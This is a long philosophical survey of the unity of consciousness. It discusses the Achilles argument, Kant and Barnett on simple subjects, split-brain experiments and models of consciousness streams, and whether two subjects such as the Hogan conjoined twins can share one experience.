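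One reply to the Achilles is that the arrangement of parts matters as well as their number. James's men stand beside one another, while the parts of a brain constantly affect one another. This reply works best against the assumption that each part of a thinker has a portion of the thought. No neuron thinks the word "curfew". A clock tells the time although its spring alone does not tell any part of it, and neurons might likewise think together although none of them does any thinking alone.

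James's example of the twelve men does not count against this possibility, because he was arguing against the idea that feelings combine into larger feelings. He allowed that many events in the nerves could lead to a single feeling. Goff (2006) could therefore use the same passage against panpsychism, the view that the smallest physical things have experiences. Panpsychists must explain how those experiences could combine into ours. Physicalists who deny that neurons feel anything avoid that problem, but they must still explain how things that feel nothing jointly produce a feeling.

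James also reported evidence that the brain's arrangement matters. If damage severs the connections between a man's auditory centre and the rest of his cortex, he can no longer connect the words he hears with his other ideas. James used this against the theory that thoughts consist of mental atoms, since such atoms should combine despite the cut. The evidence is also a problem for the theory that a soul combines the contributions of different brain centres. If each centre acted directly on the soul, a cut between two centres should not keep their contributions apart. A believer in the soul can reply that the centres must interact before they can affect it together, but then the brain does much of the combining.

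### Kant's reply

Kant thought the Achilles argument depends entirely on the claim that many ideas can form a single thought only if a single, partless subject contains them all. He argued that this is not true by definition, because the unity of a thought made up of many ideas is collective. As far as the concepts go, that unity might belong to several substances acting together, just as a body's motion is the combined motion of its parts. He also argued that pure reason cannot establish the claim from concepts alone in any other way. Experience cannot establish it either, because experience never shows that something must be so, and nobody encounters absolute simplicity in experience.

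Kant then explained why the claim seems obvious. I cannot observe another being's thinking as I observe its body, so to represent a thinking being I have to put myself in its place. When I do, I attach all of its thoughts to a single "I", because otherwise I could not say "I think" of the whole. Kant granted that a thought might be divided among many subjects, but he held that the "I" cannot be divided. So I find a single "I" whenever I imagine a thinker, and I take this to be a discovery about thinkers.

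According to Kant, the idea "I" is simple only because it is empty. It stands for something that thinks, without representing any of that thing's properties. Suppose a woman hears a noise overhead and thinks, "Something is in the attic." Her idea of "something" has no parts, but what it stands for may be a family of squirrels. In the same way, the idea "I" could be simple while the thing it stands for is a brain with billions of cells.

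Kant's reply therefore blocks the inference from "the 'I' in all my thoughts is single and has no parts" to "the thing that thinks has no parts", but it does not show that the thinker has parts. Kant does not deny that thoughts are unified or that people must think of themselves as one. He even accepts the sentence "I am simple", as long as it means only that the idea "I" contains no variety.

This objection seems decisive against Descartes, who reached his conclusion by leaving out everything about himself except that he thinks. The Achilles argument is harder to refute, because its defender can rely on the example of the eight people and their line of verse instead of the idea "I". Kant replies only that nobody has proved that the parts of one thinker are like eight separate people. Parts that act together might produce a thought as they produce a motion, but Kant did not show that they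 do. A defender who wanted only to make the conclusion probable could still use the argument.

Kant also objected that even a simple soul might not differ from matter. He held that bodies are only the way things appear to our outer senses, and that whatever underlies those appearances might itself be simple and even think. He conceded that if matter were a thing in itself, a simple soul would be entirely different from it. This objection should therefore persuade only those who accept his theory of appearances.

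### Barnett's pair of people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interest in the Cartesian argument has recently revived. Some of this work concedes that Descartes failed. Wang (2024) argues in *An Anti-physicalist Argument From the Unity of Consciousness* that Descartes's argument presumably does not establish dualism, but that physicalists still cannot easily accommodate phenomenal unity. This challenge is more modest, because an explanation of unity may exist even if physicalists lack one.

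Barnett, in *You are Simple* (2010), defends the stronger conclusion that conscious beings have no parts. He begins with what he calls the Datum, that a pair of people cannot be conscious. If you pinch your arm and I pinch mine, each of us feels a pain, but the pair of us feels nothing. Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, thinks that most philosophers of the self would accept the Datum. Barnett considers whether it holds because a pair has too few parts, because its parts are of the wrong kind or stand in the wrong relations, because it is a mere collection and not a structure, or because of some combination of these. He argues that none of these explanations works, and concludes that a pair cannot be conscious because it has parts at all.

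Adding more people does not seem to make a difference, since it is just as absurd that the world's population as a whole should taste a French fry. To test whether the arrangement of the people matters, Barnett imagines that scientists shrink two people to the size of Paul McCartney's brain hemispheres, train them to exchange signals exactly as the hemispheres do, and put them in his skull. When someone pinches McCartney's arm, the two people pass the signals along, and the words "Stop that!" come out of his mouth. Barnett allows that McCartney might survive this, but still finds it absurd that the pair would feel the pinch.

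Barnett thinks the same is true of much larger systems. In a case he adapts from Peter Unger and Arnold Zuboff, someone's neurons sit in separate containers miles apart and communicate by radio. On Mondays, billions of people send the signals in the neurons' place. Barnett finds it absurd that you could be identical to this system on a Monday, and equally absurd on a Tuesday, when the neurons send their own signals. He also imagines goggles through which McCartney's intact body looks like what it is, a vast number of widely scattered particles. He finds it no more credible that such a thing could taste a French fry than that a galaxy could.

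The goggles example is less persuasive than it first seems. Through the goggles, it would also be hard to believe that the cloud of particles was alive or singing, yet McCartney's body is alive and can sing. The sense of absurdity may come largely from seeing the particles without seeing what they do together. Ned Block considered a similar case, in which tiny spaceships piloted by aliens gradually replace the particles of our bodies, and concluded that the resulting system would be conscious, because we know that systems with brains are. Barnett objects that this assumes we are such systems. He is right, but his own method relies on intuitions about situations that nobody has faced. If people are their brains, the intuition about the goggles is false.

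The usual reason for thinking that people are their brains is that mental states vary systematically with brain states. In reply, Barnett imagines that everyone's head turns out to contain little men whose activities vary with our mental states in the same way. He doubts that we would then identify ourselves with the little men, though some of us might if enough heads were examined. Barnett says that his argument has "escape routes", and he does not expect it to persuade a confident materialist.

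One option is to explain different pairs in different ways. A pair of carrots is not conscious because the carrots are not arranged to do anything like what a brain does. A pair of people might not be conscious because no conscious thing can be part of a larger conscious thing. Merricks quotes an analogy from Theodore Sider that makes this easier to accept. A large hunk of stone contains portions that exactly match ordinary rocks, but those portions are not rocks, because whether something is a rock depends partly on what surrounds it. If consciousness is like this, a brain whose neurons feel nothing can be conscious, but a pair of conscious people cannot.

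Hilary Putnam included a similar rule in his functionalism, the theory that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it consists of. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain. Barnett points out that if only organisation matters, and no system of people can be conscious, then no system of neurons with the same organisation can be conscious either. The inference is valid, so Putnam has to allow that the nature of the parts matters, at least when the parts are themselves conscious. Oddly, whether you feel a pain could then depend on what you are part of. But a materialist may well find that easier to accept than the claim that we have no parts.

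Madden (2012), in *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject*, offers another explanation of Barnett's intuitions. He thinks that our ordinary conception of a conscious subject requires it to be in one piece, so that one could travel from any part of it to any other without crossing its boundary. A human body as we normally see it meets this requirement. Two people standing apart do not, and neither do neurons in distant containers or the scattered particles in the goggles. But two people glued together at the elbow would also seem to be in one piece, and it is no easier to believe that the glued pair has a pain of its own. Chomanski (2019) drew on experiments on the rubber-hand illusion, in which people feel a fake hand as their own, and on illusions of being in two places at once. He concluded that the results provisionally favour Barnett but do not settle the dispute.

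Even if Barnett is right about how we ordinarily conceive of conscious beings, we may be mistaken. In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (2008), he claimed only that we conceive of them as simple, and left open whether other evidence outweighs this intuition. Kant's account of how we think about other minds suggests why we might conceive of them this way. If thinking of a conscious being means putting oneself in its place, nobody can imagine being two people at once, so a conscious pair of people will seem absurd whether or not conscious beings have parts.

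## Split brains and the number of streams of consciousness

Barnett's case of two people in Paul McCartney's skull is imaginary, but surgeons have disconnected the hemispheres of living people. The hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres. In a callosotomy, a surgeon cuts part or all of it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading, usually because drugs have failed. *Visions of the Split Brain* (Corballis, 2010) describes operations in Los Angeles in the 1960s in which Phillip Vogel and Joseph Bogen also cut some smaller tracts between the hemispheres.

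Most people who meet a split-brain patient notice nothing unusual, and the patients report feeling unchanged. But in the laboratory they sometimes behave as if two people shared one body. If such a patient is a single subject whose simultaneous experiences are not all unified, the unity thesis is false.

### The keyring trial

When someone looks straight ahead, both eyes send the left half of the scene to the right hemisphere and the right half to the left hemisphere. The right hemisphere also mainly controls the left hand, and the left hemisphere the right hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere alone. This division has little effect while the callosum is intact, because the callosum carries information between the hemispheres. It rarely affects split-brain patients in daily life either, because a glance to each side shows the whole scene to both hemispheres.

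Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga kept patients from glancing at a stimulus by asking them to stare at a fixed point and flashing words or pictures to one side of it for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for the eyes to move. Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, describes a trial in which Sperry flashed "key" to the left of the point and "ring" to the right. When he asked the patient what she saw, she answered "ring" and denied seeing any other word. He then asked her to find the matching object with her left hand, which a screen hid from her view. She picked out a key, although a ring and a keyring were both within reach. When he asked what she had picked, she said it was a ring.

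Her answers make sense if the two hemispheres worked separately. "Ring" reached the left hemisphere, which controls speech, so she said "ring". "Key" reached the right hemisphere, which guided her left hand to the key. The left hemisphere received no information about what the hand had found, so when she had to name the object she could only go by the word on the right. Her behaviour never showed any grasp of "keyring".

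In other trials, a patient seems even more like two people. MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit to the left of the fixed point and taught a patient known as Joe to find it by a guessing game. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he named the right digit. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from opposing camps, point out that one person could also have behaved this way. Perhaps Joe knew the digit all along but had trouble saying it, and the game helped him.

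### What the hemispheres still share

The textbook account is that patients can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Split brain* with two patients, after scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole callosum. The patients had to detect, locate and identify shapes and pictures on either side, answering with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud, depending on the trial. They did well above chance on both sides, and it made no difference how they answered, even on trials where they said they were confident. Yet they could not tell whether a shape on the left matched a shape on the right. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. In a later essay, Pinto compares the patient to someone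 watching two video streams that are out of sync.

In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied that the hemispheres could have cooperated without belonging to one perceiver, and suggested how. Connections deep in the brain, which the surgery leaves intact, may carry rough information about where a thing is. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side. When "hot" was flashed to one hemisphere of a patient called JW and "dog" to the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew a hot dog, so the hemispheres had probably taken turns controlling the hand without combining the two meanings.

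The third way is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a small movement or signal that the other picks up. Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed the numbers from 2 to 9 in the left visual field of a patient called LB. He named them correctly but took steadily longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, doubt that cross-cueing explains the 2017 results. They argue that patients have no reason to develop elaborate cues, because eye movements keep both hemispheres informed, and that such cues could hardly carry more than one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. LB's case is evidence against the second point, since picking one number out of eight takes three bits. LB was also slow, which suggests that cueing should cause a detectable delay. Volz and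 his co-workers complain that the 2017 report gave no response times for the experiments in which patients answered aloud, so nobody can check those answers for a delay. On the trials that involved only locating things by hand, Pinto found no significant delay.

By 2020 the two sides agreed on a good deal. According to de Haan and colleagues, patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in view. They can judge whether two slanted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and they see a dot jump from one side to the other. Most cannot compare shapes or objects across the middle. De Haan and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to decide between one conscious agent and two, and proposed a new test. Researchers would ask a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity, while a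 scanner recorded each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres kept choosing differently, that would be strong evidence of two agents. Matching choices would be weaker evidence of one agent, because the remaining connections between the hemispheres might carry the choice across.

More recently, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four patients who had surgery in Germany. Three had a completely severed callosum. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon had left about a centimetre at the back. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger and the patient indicated the same finger, either on that hand or on the other one. All four did well with the same hand. With the other hand, the three with complete cuts got 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3, no better than guessing, while BT got 10 out of 10. The researchers had expected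 him to succeed only with vision, because textbooks place the fibres for touch further forward, but he succeeded on all the tests.

TJ, one of the three patients with complete cuts, insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand. Yet when he touched the fingers of either hand, she located every touch with the thumb of the same hand. Bekir and her co-workers found no sign of the unified control that Pinto had described. Their sample was small, however, and not every patient fitted the pattern. NR, who also had a complete cut, could copy block patterns equally well with either hand. The three had surgery between six months and three years before testing, whereas Pinto's patients had theirs many years before. If cross-cueing takes time to learn, both sets of results could be accurate.

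Michael Miller, who worked on the German study, told a symposium in March 2026 that some of these patients had since taken a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, again without any sign of unified control. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) includes his abstract and one by Edward de Haan, who took part in the 2017 study. De Haan's abstract repeats the earlier findings but says that the cut "does not necessarily" create two conscious perceivers, whereas the 2017 paper had concluded that it "does not create" them.

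Brain scans also support BT's results. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some fibres at the back, while complete cuts severely disrupted the coordination. The patients with complete cuts still had their deep connections, so those connections alone do not seem to be enough to maintain it.

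### Nagel's doubt about counting minds

Thomas Nagel asked in a 1971 essay how many minds a split-brain patient has, and he found something wrong with each answer. If only the left hemisphere has a mind and the right is an automaton, it is hard to explain how the right hemisphere can apparently understand a word and find the matching object by touch. If there are two minds, it is surprising that patients get through the day so smoothly. A single mind containing both "key" and "ring" with no connection between them is hard to make sense of. Saying that a patient has one mind at home and two in the laboratory doesn't help either, because the experimenter only controls what each hemisphere sees, and it would be odd if that could create a mind.

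Nagel concluded that there is no whole number of minds that these patients have. De Haan and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that a patient might have "one and a half first-person perspectives", but Nagel's point seems to be that the minds in these cases cannot be counted, even in fractions. Similarly, while a storm is slowly splitting, there may be a time when it is not true to say that there is one storm, or two, or one and a half. Nagel thought the difficulty lay in the idea of "a single person, a single subject of experience and action", as Lövgren quotes him. He suspected that ordinary minds, too, are unified only to the extent that their parts work together.

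At the 2026 symposium, Christof Koch took the opposite view. He accepts integrated information theory, on which a conscious mind is any system with more integration, measured as phi, than every system that overlaps it. As a surgeon cuts through the callosum, phi for the two hemispheres together falls. When it drops below the value for one hemisphere alone, one mind suddenly becomes two, so the number of minds is always whole. Koch counts BT's results in the theory's favour, since BT kept a few fibres and apparently one mind. But anyone who thinks that minds depend on communication between their parts could have predicted the same results, and no patient's behaviour has shown whether the change from one mind to two is sudden.

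Nagel's doubt might also be less troubling if it applies only to minds or persons. Their number could be unclear even if there is a definite answer about which experiences are phenomenally unified with each other.

### Two streams, or one that moves

A stream of consciousness, for this purpose, is a set of experiences that are all phenomenally unified with one another. The case against a single stream can be put as follows, adapting an argument of Lövgren's about the keyring trial:

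1. The patient has an experience of "key" and, at the same time, an experience of "ring".
2. She cannot use the contents of the two together in speech, reasoning or action.
3. If she cannot use them together, the experiences are not phenomenally unified.
4. So the experiences are not phenomenally unified.

The first premise is false if the right hemisphere works without any consciousness, as the brain apparently does in blindsight. People with blindsight deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance about what is there. Lövgren answers that they only guess, and only when asked. A thirsty patient with blindsight did not reach for a glass of water in front of her, although she could say where it was. The woman in the keyring trial understood a word, worked out how the object would feel and found it among several others. This is much more than guessing, but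 concluding that her right hemisphere was conscious still means inferring experience from clever behaviour. Volz and his co-workers make the same inference, and say only that they find it difficult to believe such a high level of visual cognition could occur without consciousness.

The third premise is more controversial. Bayne and Chalmers argued in 2003 that the cut might break access unity but leave phenomenal unity intact, as a bottleneck seems to do in Sperling's experiment. The comparison is loose, because Sperling's full array was too much to report, unlike the single word "keyring". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayne later gave up this view, partly because a failure of access unity is the best behavioural evidence for a failure of phenomenal unity.

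Two streams would also explain why patients sometimes do better than other people. Luck and colleagues asked people to find a target in an array of shapes. Patients found it about twice as fast when the array was divided evenly between the two sides as when it was all on one side, while people with an intact callosum were no faster.

The view has more trouble with what patients' hemispheres still share. Suppose the woman in the keyring trial is nervous about the test, and her nervousness affects both what she says and what her left hand does. Those who favour two streams can say that she has two feelings of nervousness, one in each stream. Bayne's way of counting experiences rules this out only if she is a single subject, and many who believe in two streams also believe in two subjects.

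Split-brain patients' ordinary behaviour is a further difficulty for the view that they have two streams of consciousness, because it usually appears unified. One answer is that moving around gives both hemispheres the same information, so the two streams would have much the same content and would rarely lead to conflicting actions. Another is that patients have two streams only when a task is demanding. Susan Hurley thought that the loop from action to perception, which runs through the body and its surroundings, could help to unify consciousness. Peter Godfrey-Smith supports a similar view by observing that birds, reptiles and fish have few direct connections between their hemispheres, yet most of them behave as single agents. Critics reply that people who watch and respond to one another are also linked through their surroundings, and this does not give them one consciousness.

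On the switch model, Bayne's later view, the patient has one stream of consciousness, which moves between the hemispheres with her attention. In the keyring trial, the woman would be conscious of "ring" when she answered and of "key" when her left hand began to search. The model has some experimental support, since priming one hemisphere for action sometimes seems to make the other lose awareness. Bayne also argues for it from the unity thesis. If a subject's experiences must all be unified, and the patient is one subject, she has one stream, and switching best explains how. This may be a reasonable argument, but it means the switch model cannot then be evidence for the unity thesis.

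A story Koch tells in The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* is awkward for Bayne's switch model. Asked how many seizures she had had since her operation, a patient held up two fingers of her right hand, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. Later she raised three fingers of her right hand and one of her left at the same moment. If only one hemisphere is conscious at a time, one of these answers came from an unconscious hemisphere. Bayne could accept that, but the same sort of response counts as evidence of consciousness when the stream is supposed to be in the hemisphere controlling that hand. Christopher Hill adds that attending to one place mostly takes attention from other places on the same side of the visual field, whereas the switch model requires the two sides to compete.

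### Can anyone conceive of partial unity?

On the third model, the patient has a single stream that is only partially unified. Her experiences of seeing "key" and seeing "ring" are each phenomenally unified with her nervousness, but there is nothing it is like for her to see the two words together. This easily explains what patients can and cannot share between hemispheres. It also allows unity to vary by degree, which could explain why patients seem more unified at home than in the laboratory.

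Few philosophers have accepted partial unity, usually because they find it inconceivable. Even its opponents admit that failing to imagine such a state is weak evidence against it. A stronger form of the objection is that nothing would count as imagining it. One can imagine being nervous and seeing "key", and then being nervous and seeing "ring". But imagining all three at once means imagining them as experienced together, which partial unity denies.

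Elizabeth Schechter replies that the same reasoning would also rule out two streams. No single point of view takes in both streams, so nothing would count as imagining what it is like to have both. If failing this test were enough to reject a model, we would know without doing any experiments that split-brain patients have one fully unified stream. We cannot know that without experiments, so the test must be a bad one.

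A defender of the objection might reply that the two cases differ. When I imagine two streams one after the other, I leave nothing out, since there is no further experience to imagine. When I imagine a partially unified stream in two steps, I seem to leave out the fact that the nervousness in both steps is the same feeling. This difference does not help the objection, because being nervous while seeing "key" would feel the same whether the other side shared the nervousness or had a duplicate of it. Imagination could not be expected to capture whether the feeling was shared. For the same reason, nothing in the patient's experience could distinguish partial unity from two streams with duplicate feelings. One would have to look at the brain instead, perhaps to see whether a single event underlies the nervousness on both sides. Bayne resists counting experiences in this way because it would separate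 facts about experience from anything introspection could find.

Schechter rejects partial unity for a different reason. She thinks there is good evidence that a split-brain patient contains two subjects. If so, a feeling of nervousness that seems to be shared would be two feelings, one for each subject, because she holds that experiences are distinct if their subjects are. The encyclopedia entry replies that two subjects might have overlapping physical bases, and that this overlap might be enough to produce an experience they both have.

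### Two minds in one person

Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness but is only one person. On her view, each hemisphere supports a mind that has its own experiences and thoughts and acts on its own intentions. She calls these minds R and L. The obvious objection is that neither seems to have noticed the other. In a post for The Brains Blog, *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, she observes that L, who does the talking, uses "I" for anything either of them does. L may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something R did, but never "she did it".

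Schechter explains this by how people ordinarily distinguish themselves from others. Each person feels one body from the inside and moves it directly, and other people have other bodies. R and L cannot tell themselves apart this way, because they feel and move the same body. They could infer that there were two of them, but neither could feel it. Each can still distinguish the whole patient from everyone else.

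Her argument that they are one person builds on this. A person must be able to think of herself as someone whom others observe and judge. Shyness, for example, depends on this ability. R cannot be shy in front of L, because R does not think of L as someone else. Since R and L cannot treat each other as two people, and they deal with everyone else as one, together they make up one person.

Schechter's argument is weakest where it moves from what R and L can do to whether they are one person or two. Suppose a patient learned to play the guessing game so well that L came to think of the left hand's answers as coming from somebody else. The argument suggests that there might then be two people where there had been one, although the brain had hardly changed. Schechter could accept this if, as she believes, being a person partly depends on having certain relationships with others. Someone who thinks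 that people are human animals would say that there was one person throughout.

Her view also affects whether split-brain patients are counterexamples to the unity thesis. If the subjects are R and L, each may have a perfectly unified stream, and the patient is no counterexample. If the subject is the whole human being, as Bayne defines it, and there are two streams, the patient is a counterexample.

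### What the patients' reports are worth

Split-brain patients usually feel that they are the same single person as before, but this is weaker evidence of a unified consciousness than it might seem. Pinto, Villa and their co-workers have shown how badly such a feeling can go wrong. They flashed two shapes to a patient called DDC for about an eighth of a second. He said whether the shapes were the same and rated his confidence from 1 to 3. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance and was highly confident on 21 per cent of trials. When there was one on each side, he did no better than chance, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of trials and remarked that these were much easier.

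DDC evidently had the impression of seeing both shapes together, but he was wrong about what he could do with them. Pinto, Villa and their co-workers consider whether the operation damaged his insight into his own abilities, but they prefer the explanation that his conscious processing remains unified while automatic comparison has broken down. They tested this with a slower task, in which a second symbol indicated what DDC should do with a shape he had already seen. He could combine the two even when they had appeared on opposite sides. This shows that information crossed between the hemispheres, but not that he experienced the two together, since one mind could also have received a message from another.

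Those who believe in two streams can explain his confidence too. He gave his ratings aloud, so they came through the left hemisphere, which may not have known that anything was missing. Similarly, when TJ struggled to copy a pattern with her right hand, she said that something was wrong with her vision, but she then copied it easily with her left. Schechter thinks that patients would not discover a second mind even if their actions often surprised them. People who repeatedly give up a drug and go back to it within hours ask what is wrong with them, and do not conclude that somebody else is using their body. The patients had also lived with seizures for years and knew that they had had brain surgery, so they had other explanations for feeling out of control.

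The report "I feel like one person" is therefore to be expected on any of the models. It is true if there is one stream, and if there are two, each may still seem complete from within, as in Hurley's case. *Singularity and consciousness* (2021) proposes that a feeling of being single may arise only when an organism has to produce one coherent response, while much of its experience remains disunified. Asking the right hemisphere, which can follow fairly complicated instructions and reply with the left hand, would not help either, because two separate subjects would each give the same answer as one.

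## Whether two subjects can share one experience

Elizabeth Schechter counts experiences partly by who has them, so on her view two subjects never have the same token experience, not even the two she finds in a split-brain patient. Some philosophers think two subjects could share one, and a pair of Canadian twins may be an example.

Two subjects share an experience when one token experience belongs to both of them at the same time. Suppose Ruth's sister reaches the station with a sore knee of her own. Her ache may feel exactly like Ruth's, but there are still two aches of one type. Ruth may also see her sister wince and know at once that her sister's knee hurts, but she does not feel that ache.

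It would be stranger if Ruth's ache were phenomenally unified with an experience that only her sister had, such as the taste of a peppermint. Roelofs (2016) calls this between-subjects unity in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*. Philosophers have long debated whether all of one subject's experiences must be unified, but Roelofs thinks they have neglected the converse question of whether unified experiences must all belong to one subject.

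### Three arguments against unity between subjects

One argument that they must relies on Bayne and Chalmers's notion of subsumption:

1. Whenever two experiences are unified, a further experience subsumes both.
2. Every experience belongs to some subject, who also has whatever that experience subsumes.
3. No experience belongs to more than one subject.
4. So if Ruth's ache were unified with her sister's taste of peppermint, a single subject would have both.
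5. By premise 3, that subject would be identical to Ruth and also to her sister, which is impossible.

Roelofs rejects premise 3, that two subjects cannot share an experience. Giving up premise 1 would be worse, because if there were nothing it was like to have the ache and the taste together, it would be hard to see why anyone would call them unified. Premise 3 is plausible for subjects with no parts in common, but Roelofs thinks it fails for subjects that overlap. When the roof of a car has a scratch, the car has that same scratch. If conjoined twins share a liver, both metabolise alcohol when it does, but only one process is going on. Similarly, if a person and that person's brain are both subjects, they may share one headache. Experience would still be private in the sense that only the overlapping subjects who have it can know it by having it, whereas anyone can in principle investigate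 a physical fact.

These comparisons show that a whole can share some properties with its parts, but not that pain is one of them. A car with a flat, scratched roof is scratched but not flat. The reply also implies that, because Ruth and her sister have no parts in common, their ache and taste could be unified only if the sisters were parts of a larger subject that had both experiences. Roelofs accepts this surprising consequence, and suggests that radio transmitters in two people's brains might create such a subject. Barnett would presumably call this absurd, as he does in the case where two shrunken people exchange signals inside Paul McCartney's skull.

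Another argument is that when experiences are unified, each affects how the others feel. For example, black discs with pieces missing can look like whole discs partly hidden by a white triangle, but only when they are arranged the right way. If all unified experiences affect one another in some such way, and Ruth's ache is unified with her sister's taste of peppermint, then the taste affects how the ache feels. But Ruth does not have the taste, so the ache should feel to her as it would without it. The same ache would then feel two different ways, which is impossible if an experience is essentially the way it feels.

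Roelofs replies that the argument confuses two kinds of dependence. How the ache feels depends on what it is unified with, not on what else Ruth is experiencing. So the ache could feel to Ruth as it does partly because of a taste she doesn't experience. This removes the contradiction but adds force to the remaining objection, that nobody can imagine what such an ache would be like.

In response, Roelofs points out that people are often aware of things as present but hidden. Someone looking at a coffee cup sees only the front, but sees it as the front of something with a back. People may be aware of each other's feelings in a similar way when they see anger in a face but take the anger itself to be hidden. Ruth's ache might seem to her like one side of something whose other side she could not feel.

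But unity between subjects is supposed to be the same relation that unifies Ruth's own experiences, and those are not hidden from her. Roelofs answers that someone can see the front of a cup directly and the back of it in a mirror, even though the direct view still hides the back. In the same way, Ruth's ache might point to the screech of the train without containing it, while she also heard the screech. This makes unity between subjects easier to imagine, but feeling that her ache pointed to another experience would be poor evidence that the unity was real, because Ruth could feel this even if no other subject had that experience. Roelofs also allows that unity may require causal links between the two subjects' experiences.

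### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in October 2006, are conjoined at the head, and a thin band of tissue appears to connect their brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, calls it a thalamic bridge because he believes it links one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays signals from most of the senses, so a signal from Krista's eyes or skin might cross the bridge and continue through Tatiana's brain. Dominus (2011), in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, reports that neuroscientists who saw a single scan hesitated to confirm this anatomy, though many of them thought a working connection was likely.

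The philosopher Tom Cochrane could find no peer-reviewed report on the twins (*A case of shared consciousness*, 2020), and Kang knew of no controlled studies (*Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, 2022). Doctors have run some tests but have not published the results. When the girls were two, their surgeon covered Krista's eyes, flashed a strobe light into Tatiana's, and recorded a strong electrical response from the back of Krista's brain. The test also worked with the girls' roles reversed. The technique can't precisely locate the response, but a response in the girl whose eyes were covered suggests that signals cross between the brains.

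In 2011, hospital staff recorded the girls' brain responses to sights, sounds and touches. *Tatiana and Krista go to school* (Maclean's, 2011) reports the results as their mother described them: Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, and Krista through one of Tatiana's. But an electrical response shows only that a signal has arrived, not that the girl saw anything.

The evidence about what the twins experience comes from what they say and do. In a documentary, each girl can tell where someone is touching her sister while her own eyes are covered. Dominus heard one twin precisely name a toy that only her sister could see, but at other times the girls failed. Their neurologist once showed Tatiana a toy turkey and asked Krista, who could not see it, what it was. "Robin?" she said. The neurologist found this extraordinary, but one near miss by a four-year-old is weak evidence.

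The anecdotes also vary with the teller. Dominus writes that Krista likes ketchup and that Tatiana has tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she was not eating it. Tom Cochrane says Tatiana is the one who likes it. In a scene from a 2017 documentary, one girl says her sister has a headache, and both are soon in distress. Cochrane attributes the remark to Krista, and Kang attributes it to Tatiana.

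Nearly everyone who knows Krista and Tatiana takes them to be two people. They have different personalities, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. When they were four, Krista told their mother "I am just me", and Tatiana then said the same. Tom Cochrane grants that one consciousness might conceivably produce all this, but he thinks the best evidence for two consciousnesses is that each girl seems able to move some limbs that her sister cannot.

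### Sharing, copying or communicating

If there are two subjects, there are at least three ways to explain why both girls cry when Krista hurts her arm. One is that Tatiana picks up cues from Krista. David Carmel, a cognitive neuroscientist, suggested to Dominus that each girl might feel her sister's tiny movements and have learned what they mean. Controlled experiments could test this. The twins say that they talk to each other in their heads, so Tom Cochrane proposes asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together. If others could repeat the result of the strobe test, it would be hard to explain by cues alone.

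A second explanation is that the bridge carries signals that give Tatiana a pain of her own. The signal might divide before either girl feels anything, or Krista's pain might cause a similar one in Tatiana. Either way, there are two pains, one of them in effect a copy. A third explanation is that the girls share a single pain.

The twins' reports could not distinguish copying from sharing, because each girl would say the same thing in either case. Brain recordings would favour copying if they showed that the relevant activity in the two brains was clearly out of step, but activity that was in step would fit both explanations. Tom Cochrane still thinks there is a real difference. If someone could change how the pain itself felt to one girl without changing how it felt to the other, there would have to be two pains. No current technique is precise enough to try this.

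He therefore argues for sharing from general facts about the brain:

1. The brain has no single place where everything becomes conscious. Each aspect of a conscious experience is located where the brain processes that aspect.
2. The brain processes important aspects of pain in the thalamus and at earlier stages.
3. When Krista hurts her arm, the signal reaches Tatiana only after Krista's brain has done this processing.
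4. So those aspects of the pain are located in Krista's brain, and both girls have them.

Other aspects, such as judging exactly where the pain is, could still differ between the girls. This might explain why, when Tatiana hurt herself in a sledging accident, Krista said that she felt it but that it did not hurt.

Many theories of consciousness threaten premise 1. On Jesse Prinz's theory, for instance, a perception becomes conscious only when the brain has integrated it at a fairly high level and made it available to working memory. The twins might then share only the unconscious early stages of pain. Tom Cochrane replies that a content can become conscious without being copied elsewhere. Copying would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what is already there.

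He may be right about this without having shown that the girls share an experience. When two people read the same page, there are two readings. Similarly, if one process makes the pain conscious for Krista and a separate process in Tatiana's brain makes it conscious for her, the girls might have two experiences of one content. The argument also needs the claim that an experience is more like the content that becomes conscious than the process that makes it conscious.

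Kang argues that people who shared an experience would each keep their special access to their own minds. Suppose Krista and Tatiana share a headache. The pain itself justifies Tatiana in believing "I am in pain". To be justified in believing "Krista is in pain", she also needs reason to think that their pains normally go together. If she learned that they no longer did, she would lose her justification for the belief about Krista but not for the belief about herself. Kang also suspects that a shared experience would feel no different from an unshared one, in which case neither girl could tell by introspection whether the headache was shared.

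### How many small subjects could make a large one

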